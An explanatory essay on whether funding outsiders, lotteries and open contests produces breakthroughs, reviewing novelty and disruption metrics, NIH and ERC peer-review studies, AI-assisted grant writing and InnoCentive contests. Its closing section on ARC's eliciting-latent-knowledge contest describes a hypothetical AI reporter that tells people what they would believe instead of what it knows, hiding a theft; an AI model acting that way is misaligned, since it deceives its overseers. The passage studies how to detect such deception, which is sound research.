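# Does funding independent outsiders produce breakthroughs on neglected research problems?

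## What outsiders, neglected problems and breakthroughs are, and how they are measured

Most public funders of research choose projects by peer review, in which experts in a field score or rank the proposals and the money goes to those near the top. Critics believe that this favours safe work by established people, and that a funder who wants breakthroughs should back people from outside the field, tolerate more failures, or choose some projects at random. Several kinds of programme follow from that belief. A high-risk scheme accepts a high chance of failure in return for a chance of an unusually large result. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are fundable, and the funder draws lots among some or all of those. Regranting gives chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. Whether such programmes yield discoveries that ordinary review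 would miss is an empirical question, but it is hard to pin down because people who ask it mean different things by "outsider".

### New, unaffiliated, unusual or neglected

An outsider works on a problem in one field after training or working in another. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who switched to biology in the 1950s. Although new to biology, Szilard was a professor at the University of Chicago, not an amateur working alone.

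An independent researcher, whether expert or not, has no research post at a university, company or institute. The famous example is Albert Einstein, who worked at the Swiss patent office in 1905. He had a physics diploma and published in the leading German physics journal, so he was not the outsider that popular accounts often describe.

Unusual ideas can also come from people who are neither independent nor outsiders. In 2001 Peter Klein and colleagues showed that valproic acid, an old drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. The finding connected two separate areas of knowledge and led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment. Klein was a biomedical scientist backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder.

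A problem is neglected if it attracts few people or little money relative to its importance, regardless of who works on it. AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is a young field in which several funders now back independent researchers, and it contains both crowded problems and problems that few people work on. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can do well in training without having learned what its developers meant. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

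Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models according to their output, and 10 to 50 on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A machine-learning professor who studies unlearning by standard methods has chosen a problem few people work on, but is not an outsider, independent or unconventional. The headcounts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. The definition of a neglected problem also requires a judgement of importance, on which people in the field disagree.

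A funder who confuses these properties can waste money. For example, a funder who wants unusual ideas but pays for unaffiliated people may get conventional ideas from people who lack colleagues.

### Established agendas and "pre-paradigmatic" fields

An established agenda is a line of research with agreed questions, methods and standards of success. It is also called on-paradigm work, a phrase that goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he thought scientists spend most of their time on "normal science". He compared this to solving a crossword, because the solver expects an answer to exist, knows roughly how to find it, and succeeds or fails mainly by skill. A paradigm, in Kuhn's narrower sense, is an admired solution that serves as a model. It suggests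 further puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging the answers. Researchers ignore results that do not fit, or explain them away, until enough troublesome ones accumulate to cause a crisis and sometimes a revolution.

Advocates of outsiders like to cite Kuhn on scientific revolutions, but he also thought that scientists' conservatism made normal science productive, because a community that constantly argues about fundamentals accumulates little knowledge. A reviewer who prefers proposals within the existing paradigm may be protecting that productivity.

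Kuhn also described an earlier, "pre-paradigm" period, in which rival schools have different theories and procedures and spend much of their energy arguing over first principles. It ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that followers of the others join it. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic in this sense because researchers have no universally agreed description of the alignment problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes alignment as becoming established as a core branch of AI safety, but still repeats the charge that work on aligning AI with human values is vague and internally inconsistent.

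If no school has won in alignment, a funder's expert reviewers are each expert in one school, and outsiders have less orthodoxy to be ignorant of. But alignment aims to build something that works, and engineers can work with several sets of methods at once, so the lack of a single paradigm may be permanent and fairly harmless. Individual agendas within the field, such as iterative alignment, already have working methods and hundreds of staff, so the contrast between established and exploratory work makes sense there too.

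### Citations and rare combinations

A breakthrough is a result that changes what others in a field work on or can do. Nobody has a direct count of such results, so researchers usually use citations and call a paper a "big hit" if it is among the top 1% most cited for its field and year. This method is easy to apply to millions of papers, but it misses influence that spreads through conversation, software or trained students. It also measures attention rather than accuracy, so a false result can count as a big hit.

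Whether a paper counts as a breakthrough also depends on when its citations are counted. Wang and colleagues tracked citations to about 660,000 articles from 2001 over 15 years. Highly novel papers, by their measure, had 57% higher odds of becoming big hits than comparable papers with no novelty. Yet over periods shorter than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. That advantage came from citations in other disciplines, and in their home fields they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. An evaluation three years after a grant would therefore tend to undercount the successes that a high-risk scheme is meant to produce.

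Novelty means how unusual a piece of work is, and common measures of it are based on rare combinations in a paper's reference list. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers with how often they did when the citations were shuffled at random. It scored each paper on its typical pair and on its more unusual pairs. Of the papers that combined a very conventional core with some rare pairs, 9.11% reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 5.82% of conventional papers without rare pairs, 5.33% of papers with rare pairs but no conventional core, and 2.05% of papers with neither. The most successful mixture was therefore mostly conventional, which fits an insider with one odd idea at least as well as a newcomer.

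Wang and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted only journal pairs that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to a pair the less the two journals' patterns of co-citation resembled each other:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Klein's valproic acid paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and the paper's score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. By contrast, 89% of all the papers had no new pair.

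These scores only partly match experts' judgments of novelty. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared them with the tags that biologists attach to papers on a recommendation service. A revised form of the Uzzi score mostly agreed with the experts, but weakly. A rise of one standard deviation went with 7.47% more "new finding" tags. The Wang score agreed with only some of the tags, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the findings on big hits and delayed recognition. Measures based on a paper's text may do better. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports closer agreement with expert tags than the Uzzi score shows.

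Even a perfect novelty score would leave out breakthroughs that come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation, and it would not measure whether an idea worked.

### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 for patents, and others soon applied it to papers. It is meant to separate work that replaces its predecessors from work that builds on them. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, set out the calculation. Take one paper and sort the later literature into those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite its references but not the paper (R). Then

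D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score, D, runs from −1 to 1. If later authors cite the paper but no longer cite the earlier work it references, F is large and D is high. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 120 has a D of 0.2.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with three citations can get a higher score than that, since D is 0.33 when F = 2, B = 1 and R = 0. They also reanalysed the data from a recent study of scientists' ages and found that the countries with the largest shares of "disruptive" papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), against 26.9% for China. They think the index tracks citation habits, such as a preference for local sources.

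Some evidence supports the disruption index. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) describes a survey in which scholars named disruptive and consolidating papers in their own fields. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. The results for prize-winning work are more mixed. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the index on papers linked to major prizes and similar honours, among 10.7 million others. They calculated how often each measure ranked a randomly chosen honoured paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where chance would give 50%. The original index averaged 47% over five kinds of honour, the best variant 88%, and a plain citation count 95%. The comparison somewhat favoured citation counts,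 because prizes tend to go to work that is already famous.

The two results are compatible if many breakthroughs do not displace anything. Larrègue and Gingras cite earlier research that found most breakthroughs answered a question researchers in the field were already asking and fitted the existing literature.

Comparisons across decades are even less reliable. A widely reported 2023 study found that papers and patents had grown steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) traced the decline to records with no references. B and R are zero for those records, so D is automatically 1. When they are excluded, the trend almost disappears. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) disputes this and lists other studies that found a decline, including one on Japanese woodblock prints.

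Novelty and disruption scores have another flaw when applied to outsiders. A physicist who enters biology cites physics papers, which creates rare journal pairs whether or not the idea is good. Biologists who cite the physicist's paper will seldom cite those physics papers too, which keeps B low. Outsiders may therefore score well simply because they have read different journals, so long-run citations, though crude, are a safer measure of their results.

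### Survivorship bias and the best of ten

Stories about outsiders suffer from survivorship bias because people remember the ones who succeeded and nobody keeps a list of those who failed. Suppose that the histories of science contain 20 celebrated discoveries by outsiders. The success rate was one in ten if 200 outsiders tried and one in a thousand if 20,000 did, but the list of 20 names would look the same either way. The remedy is to count everyone who tried. Wang and colleagues did this for papers, though not for outsiders. Compared with papers of no novelty, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of landing in the top tenth by citations rather than the middle, and 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth.

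A high failure rate does not by itself make exploration a bad investment. What matters as well is outcome variance, meaning how widely the results of a set of projects are spread. Imagine a funder who can back ten projects. Established ones have results with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while exploratory ones have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

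- Established: 10 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 13.1
- Exploratory: 8 + 1.54 × 6 ≈ 17.2

Exploratory projects have a lower average result than established ones, 8 compared with 10, so the established kind does better when there is only one project. With two projects, the expected best result is already slightly higher for the exploratory kind.

The example assumes a funder who gains only from the best project and can recognise it. If every result counts, the ten established projects are worth 100 in total and the ten exploratory ones 80. The example also assumes that results are independent. Ten exploratory projects that share a mistaken premise will fail together, and a correlation of about 0.7 among them would eliminate their advantage. Finally, it assumes that results are normally distributed. A long upper tail would favour exploration further, and a ceiling on what any project can achieve would weaken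 the case for it.

The example's most important assumption is a threefold difference in spread. Wang and colleagues estimated that the dispersion of citations was 18% higher for highly novel papers, which makes the standard deviation at most 9% larger if average citations are equal. With a gap of that size and the same two means, the best of ten exploratory projects would come to about 11.4, below the 13.1 for established projects. This calculation cannot show how any real programme would turn out, because citations are not normally distributed and a paper is not a project. But it does give funders a reason not to assume that the spread is large.

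### The comparisons a funder would want

To test the popular claim, a funder would compare outsiders with insiders on the same problem, a lottery with peer review on the same pool of proposals, and high-risk grants with ordinary grants of the same size to similar people. Few studies make any of these comparisons cleanly.

Researchers cannot assign people's training at random. Outsiders choose when to enter a field, often because they have a tool that suits it, and they may choose different problems from insiders. Lotteries assign grants at random, but usually only among proposals that reviewers have already judged fundable, so comparing winners with losers shows the effect of funding within that group. To learn whether a lottery selects better projects than reviewers do, a funder would have to randomly assign whole batches of proposals to either a lottery or reviewer selection. High-risk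 schemes tend to change several things at once, such as grant length, freedom to change direction and who applies, so a good result has several possible causes.

Breakthroughs are rare, which makes a scheme's effect on them harder to detect. Suppose 1% of ordinary papers become big hits and a new scheme doubles the rate to 2%. A study would need roughly 2,300 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, but many schemes fund only a few dozen projects.

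## How expert reviewers treat unusual proposals

Any alternative to peer review has to do better than the reviewers it replaces. The best evidence on how good those reviewers are comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government agency that funds more biomedical research than any other organisation. The NIH sends each application to one of about 200 committees of specialists. Up to three members read and score it. The committee drops the weakest 40 to 50% of applications, then all its members discuss and score the rest. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

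### What review scores predict

In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 with the grants' results. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that cited either the grant or its publications.

Reviewers might give good scores to famous applicants who would have done well anyway. To account for this, Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications and citations, degrees, experience, previous grants, institution, gender and, in part, ethnicity. Even then, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had evidently learned something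 from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

In their data, the same drop in score went with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Scores predicted the most extreme successes best, which one would not expect if reviewers routinely marked down the boldest projects, as critics of peer review claim.

However, Li and Agha could only follow projects that the NIH had funded. They thought it unlikely that reviewers were rejecting many high-potential applications, because better scores went with better results among the funded projects. That is a reasonable guess about ordinary proposals but less safe for very unusual ones, since few of them would be in the data if reviewers tended to reject them. About 1% of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, probably because NIH staff had overruled the reviewers. In that group,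 worse scores went with more citations, so the staff seem to have spotted some good projects that the reviewers had missed.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse and some of its institutes stop at around the 10th percentile. Within that range, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, picking the one with the better percentile would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

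Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues estimated that each percentile point corresponded to a difference of about 9.6 citations, so two grants five points apart would differ by 48 on average. But the standard deviation of citations per grant in the full sample was 574. An agency that funds thousands of projects therefore gains something by following the scores, but an applicant at the 12th percentile who loses to one at the 7th has mostly been unlucky.

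Both teams also found that the grants with the very best scores stood out. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned clearly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha calculated that a grant near the 0th percentile would produce 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one near the 10th, a difference about equal to the average grant's total output of such papers. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004. Reviewers can apparently recognise a few exceptional proposals but have trouble ranking the many strong ones just below.

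### Weak proposals are easier to agree on

Neither analysis shows how well reviewers screen out weak proposals, because the NIH did not fund those. Evidence on screening comes from comparing reviewers with each other. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers could differ by two points on a weak application and still agree to reject it. But for a funder who only has to decide yes or no, agreement on the decision matters more than agreement on the score.

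In the best-known study of reviewer disagreement, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. These were all strong applications that the NIH had funded, either at once or after revision. The reviewers did not agree at all about which were better, and the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

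Others have cited this result as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why it is not. The usual measure of agreement is

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance between proposals, E is the variance between reviewers of the same proposal, and n is the number of reviewers whose scores the funder averages. If all the proposals are excellent, V is close to zero and so is the reliability, however competent the reviewers are.

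Erosheva and colleagues then studied 2,076 NIH applications from the whole range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for three together, which is good by one common rule of thumb. When they kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, the reliability estimate fell to zero. That probably exaggerates the effect, because they used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement. Pier and colleagues, by contrast, used applications that other reviewers had picked.

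A much larger study had less encouraging results for the full range of applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they had three to five. The researchers had predicted that specialists in an application's subject would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores diverged about 15% more. Lasting differences between reviewers, such as habitually harsh marking, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training the harsh reviewers would not help much.

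### An experiment on novelty

Random disagreement hurts all kinds of proposal equally. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned part of a real grant competition at an American medical school to find out whether reviewers also mark down unusual proposals (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). An open call for research ideas on hormone-related disease drew 150 proposals of about six pages, each by a single scientist. The 12 best would each win $2,500 and a better chance at a later round of $1 million in grants.

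The evaluators were 142 researchers at the school with an average of 101 publications. Roughly a third had published on hormone-related disease, a third had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection with the subject. The organisers randomly assigned each evaluator 15 proposals, which made 2,130 pairings, and hid applicants' and evaluators' names from each other. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research.

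Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to a proposal. A librarian tagged the proposals with the standard subject terms used to index medical papers, and the researchers compared these with the terms on the evaluator's own papers. Because they had assigned the proposals at random, they could attribute any difference in scores between close and distant evaluators to expertise. The closest experts scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did, probably because experts notice more of a proposal's problems.

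The researchers used the same terms to measure novelty, which they defined as the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs. If 6 of those are new, its novelty is 9%. The researchers then ranked the proposals by novelty.

Scores rose with novelty at first, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Under a straight-line fit, which misses this pattern, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, length and the applicant's record.

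This finding is weaker than the one on expertise because nobody can assign novelty at random. The sample is also smaller, with 689 scores for at most 72 proposals, all from within the university. The penalty on the most novel fifth may therefore be based on about 15 proposals.

The experiment also casts doubt on two popular remedies. The first is to use reviewers whose expertise is further from the proposal's topic. These reviewers gave higher scores overall, but they penalised novelty as much as the close experts did. The second is to look for proposals that divide reviewers instead of averaging their scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that averaging works against novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, however, scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for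 conventional ones. If that is typical, a funder who looked for divided opinions would not find many more novel projects.

### Novel researchers at the European Research Council

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-gain research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) used the ERC's own data to test whether its panels welcome unusual applicants. They used the novelty of applicants' past publications as a proxy for risk-taking. Reinhilde Veugelers sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

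Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win a grant, according to the extracts in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022). The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, and it also applied to applicants whose earlier work included highly successful papers. Winning a grant did not lead senior researchers to take significantly more risks. Early-career winners took more risks afterwards, but only compared with applicants rejected at the second stage of selection.

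The same three researchers had earlier found that novel papers take longer to be cited, which may help explain the early-career penalty. A young applicant may have only recent papers, so a panel that relies on citation counts will judge the novel ones before they have gathered many citations. Panels short of time are likely to rely on these counts, and Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reports the researchers' view that overwhelmed ERC panels had resorted to short-cuts.

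A reply in Science|Business defends the panels by citing grantees whose work led to a prototype quantum internet, among other successes. These examples show that the ERC has funded some excellent pioneering research, but not what it turned down. A better objection is that the study measures people's past papers and not their proposals, which can be more or less unusual than their earlier work. The study also covers only the ERC's first years, from 2007 to 2013.

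A leading Swiss programme shows the same pattern as the ERC. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) looked at all the applications to the programme and found that scientists who do novel research were more likely than others to apply, but got lower ratings and were less likely to win funding.

### Bias or good judgement?

Novel proposals may be worse on average. Many combinations of ideas are new because other scientists considered them and saw that they would not work. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They found that a little novelty helps a proposal and a lot hurts it, which roughly matches the citation record, where mostly conventional papers with a few rare combinations did best. Reviewers who prefer a modest amount of novelty may be making a fair prediction.

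Some evidence suggests that quality alone doesn't explain why unusual proposals score lower. In a simulation of NIH review, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* gave reviewers proposals with identical descriptions of innovation, but made the research approach or the investigator look riskier in some versions. Reviewers tended to give those versions lower marks for innovation too. Unusual projects often have less tested methods, so they could lose marks twice for the same weakness. The ERC penalty also persisted among applicants who had already produced highly successful work.

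To tell bias from good judgement, a funder would need to compare the later results of novel and conventional projects that received the same score. Suppose reviewers give 6 out of 10 to 100 novel proposals and 100 conventional ones, and the funder pays for all 200. If the two groups do equally well on average, the reviewers marked novelty down by about the right amount. If the novel group does better, they marked it down too much, and if it does worse, too little. The funder would have to wait well over three years before counting citations. It would also have to fund some proposals that reviewers rejected, perhaps chosen by lottery, because the most unusual ones may never reach a score of 6.

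Even if novel and conventional proposals did equally well on average, a funder seeking breakthroughs should prefer the novel ones if their results varied more. Reviewers asked for the most promising proposals will naturally be wary of a project that will probably fail, so the funder would need to change its instructions to them or the way it uses their scores.

### When almost every proposal looks good

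All the studies above used proposals that applicants wrote largely without AI. In a February 2026 preprint, *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula examined recent scores in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, an EU scheme for early-career researchers. About 5% of proposals fell below the quality threshold of 70%, down from about 20% in earlier years. They attribute this bunching of scores near the top to the spread of AI writing tools.

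The timing is consistent with AI having raised the scores. Munger notes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that they followed a steady trend from 2018 to 2024, then jumped in 2025. But one jump in one scheme cannot show how much of the change came from AI. Applicants may have improved, reviewers may have become more generous, and some of the AI-assisted proposals may describe better research as well as being better written.

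Applications also rose, from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. These figures, combined with the shares of proposals below the threshold, mean that about five acceptable proposals competed for each fellowship in 2024 and about ten in 2025. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded.

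Score compression makes rankings less reliable for the reason Erosheva and colleagues gave. It reduces the variance between proposals, while reviewers may disagree as much as before. In their NIH figures, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. If the real differences between proposals, as reviewers perceive them, halved while disagreement stayed the same, the variance between proposals would fall to a quarter and the reliability of three reviewers would drop to about 0.28. A funder could still rank the proposals to the nearest point, but the order would mostly reflect which reviewers each one happened to get.

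Compression also weakens screening, which reviewers used to do fairly well. A muddled proposal was once a sign of muddled thinking, or at least of little effort. If AI tools can produce a clear and complete application for anyone, reviewers have to judge the science without that clue, and fewer weak projects will be rejected at the initial screening. Bulla and Mikula conclude that funders should consider lotteries. Munger warns that applicants who believe they are already in a lottery will submit more proposals, which would make the problem worse.

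Applications to 12 other funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, plans to test having its own staff screen applications first, and to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. Interviews may show whether applicants understand their own proposals, though they may also favour confident speakers.

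AI may also make proposals more conventional. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential American proposals and 131,000 awards, which linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that NIH proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were closer to work the agency had already funded and more likely to win. These are correlations, and applicants with conventional ideas may be more likely to use AI tools. But if the tools do make proposals more like past winners, reviewers will see fewer unusual ideas, and a funder could not correct that by changing how it chooses among applications.

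## Open contests: InnoCentive's industrial problems and the alignment prizes

In an open contest, the organiser publishes a problem, lets anyone attempt it and pays only for answers. Nobody has to predict from a proposal who will succeed, so contests avoid many of the difficulties reviewers have with unusual plans. The organiser still has to recognise a good answer, which is much easier for some problems than for others.

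### How a laboratory problem became a contest

The best-studied contests are those of InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly and opened in 2001. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems that 26 firms posted there in its first few years. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after years of work.

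A firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote up the problem in two or three pages, with the criteria for a solution, a deadline and a prize. Prizes averaged about $30,000 and ranged from $2,000 to $105,000. For 58% of the problems, entrants had to show by experiment that their solution worked, while the rest required only a reasoned written answer. InnoCentive emailed its registered users, who eventually numbered about 80,000, and anyone who accepted the terms could read the full statement. Entrants could not see each other's work. Scientists at the firm judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and could award one prize, several or none.

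On average, 241 people read each full problem statement and 10 sent in an answer. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved, or 29.5%. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) acknowledged in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* that they had no success rate for ordinary laboratories to compare this with, although it looks impressive for problems on which the firms were stuck. Two of the paper's four authors worked for InnoCentive.

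The contests were cheap for the firms because unsuccessful entrants went unpaid. Entrants who answered a survey had spent an average of 43 hours on their entries. If that was typical, all the entries together took about 70,000 hours, or more than 1,400 hours for each problem solved.

### How much distance helped

Jeppesen and Lakhani sent the survey to all 993 people who had submitted an answer, and 320 completed it. Respondents rated whether the problem was inside their field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). The average was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working fairly close to their own field. About 65% had doctorates, so most were trained scientists, though some were working outside their specialities.

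People choose whether to enter, which can distort a comparison of winners with losers, so the researchers used a two-stage model. The first stage predicted which of 12,786 people who had opened a problem would submit an answer. The second predicted which surveyed entrants would win, adjusting for the first stage, hours worked, scientific interests and familiarity with similar problems.

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each extra point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Their type of regression normally gives changes in probability, so they may have meant 3.3 percentage points, a much larger effect. The unadjusted data are easier to interpret. About 12% of the surveyed entrants had won, and the correlation between distance and winning was 0.09. Together, these imply a chance of winning of about 9% for someone entirely inside the field and 18% for someone entirely outside it.

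Even a doubling of the chance of winning would matter to a funder, but the evidence for it is thin. The unadjusted correlation was not statistically significant. The adjusted result was barely significant at the usual 5% level, and was no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers excluded the 36 entrants who had worked in teams.

Individual cases make it plausible that outsiders succeed by applying methods from their own fields. One firm could not work out the significance of a tissue abnormality in a drug study, and neither could leading toxicologists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. Most winners also adapted an existing solution, their own or someone else's.

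Lakhani and colleagues also found that a problem was more likely to be solved if its entrants differed more in their scientific interests, while the number of entries made no significant difference. Individual winners tended to be specialists. The benefit of opening a problem to outsiders may therefore come more from the chance that someone in a varied crowd already knows a suitable method than from any one person's fresh perspective.

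Jeppesen and Lakhani also tested whether women did better, on the theory that people the scientific establishment excludes see its problems differently. They report that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4%. A female chemist who works on a chemistry problem is not an outsider, though, and the estimate depends on seven women among the 39 winners in the survey. Among all 993 entrants, the gap was smaller. Nine of the 113 women won (8.0%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women were also less likely than men to enter after reading a problem, so those who did enter may have been surer of their answers.

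### What the InnoCentive results leave out

Only about 7% of the people who opened a problem submitted an answer to one. A physicist who reads a chemistry problem and sees nothing to contribute will close the page, and will never be counted as an outsider who failed. The advantage of distance therefore applies to people who already believed they had an answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extrapolating it, and expect success to fall again at greater distances. A funder who recruited outsiders and assigned them problems could get much worse results. In ordinary research, scientists who move into an unfamiliar field tend to produce work with less impact, an effect called the "pivot penalty".

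The choice of problems also favoured outsiders. Suppose a firm's chemists solve 80 of their 100 problems and post the other 20, and outsiders solve six of those. The outsiders will look better on the posted problems, although the chemists have solved far more. InnoCentive's record is good evidence that outsiders can help when insiders are stuck, but it provides little evidence about who should work on a problem first.

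Finally, the firms may have preferred answers that differed from their own failed attempts. In interviews for a later study, InnoCentive's staff said firms looked for novelty, among other things, in a winner.

That study, Acar and van den Ende's *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (2016), used the same seven-point scale with 230 people who had entered contests between late 2009 and 2012. Distance by itself made no clear difference. The odds ratio was 0.99 per point, where 1 means no effect, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.29 includes both a modest advantage and a modest disadvantage. The time people spent on their entries was a much better predictor.

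Distance did matter in combination with how much time people spent and how widely they drew on knowledge. Among those who had put in many hours, people far from the problem's field did best if they drew on a narrow range of knowledge, and people close to it did best if they drew on a wide one. Acar and van den Ende had predicted this pattern, reasoning that outsiders need to concentrate to fit an idea from their own field to an unfamiliar one, while insiders need to look around to escape the usual solutions. Among people who had spent little time, distance hardly mattered.

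This pattern needs confirmation because it comes from a small sample and relies on entrants' own accounts of their methods, given after the event. If it holds, a funder should look for outsiders who have one relevant tool and the time to apply it, rather than hold a weekend of brainstorming across disciplines.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The problems in AI alignment contests have been much less clearly defined. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, held a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows.

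In ARC's standard example, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what will happen there. A thief might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and the system might predict both the theft and the film. Anyone watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The task is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions using the system's internal information, to report that the diamond is gone.

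Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a truthful reporter gives the same answers as one that reports what a human would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training therefore does not favor the truthful reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* let entrants win money without solving the whole problem. The organisers had already listed situations in which earlier training methods would fail, and a proposed method won at least $5,000 if it dealt with all of them, so that the organisers had to invent a new counterexample to defeat it. They reserved the top prize of $50,000 for an idea that was new to them and either very promising or especially hard to break.

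One of the winners, Sam Marks, suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might make ten attempts, putting the screen up a little faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A truthful reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while one that imitates a human viewer says "stolen" nine times and then "safe". The organisers replied that a system might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Even truthful answers from that system could change sharply.

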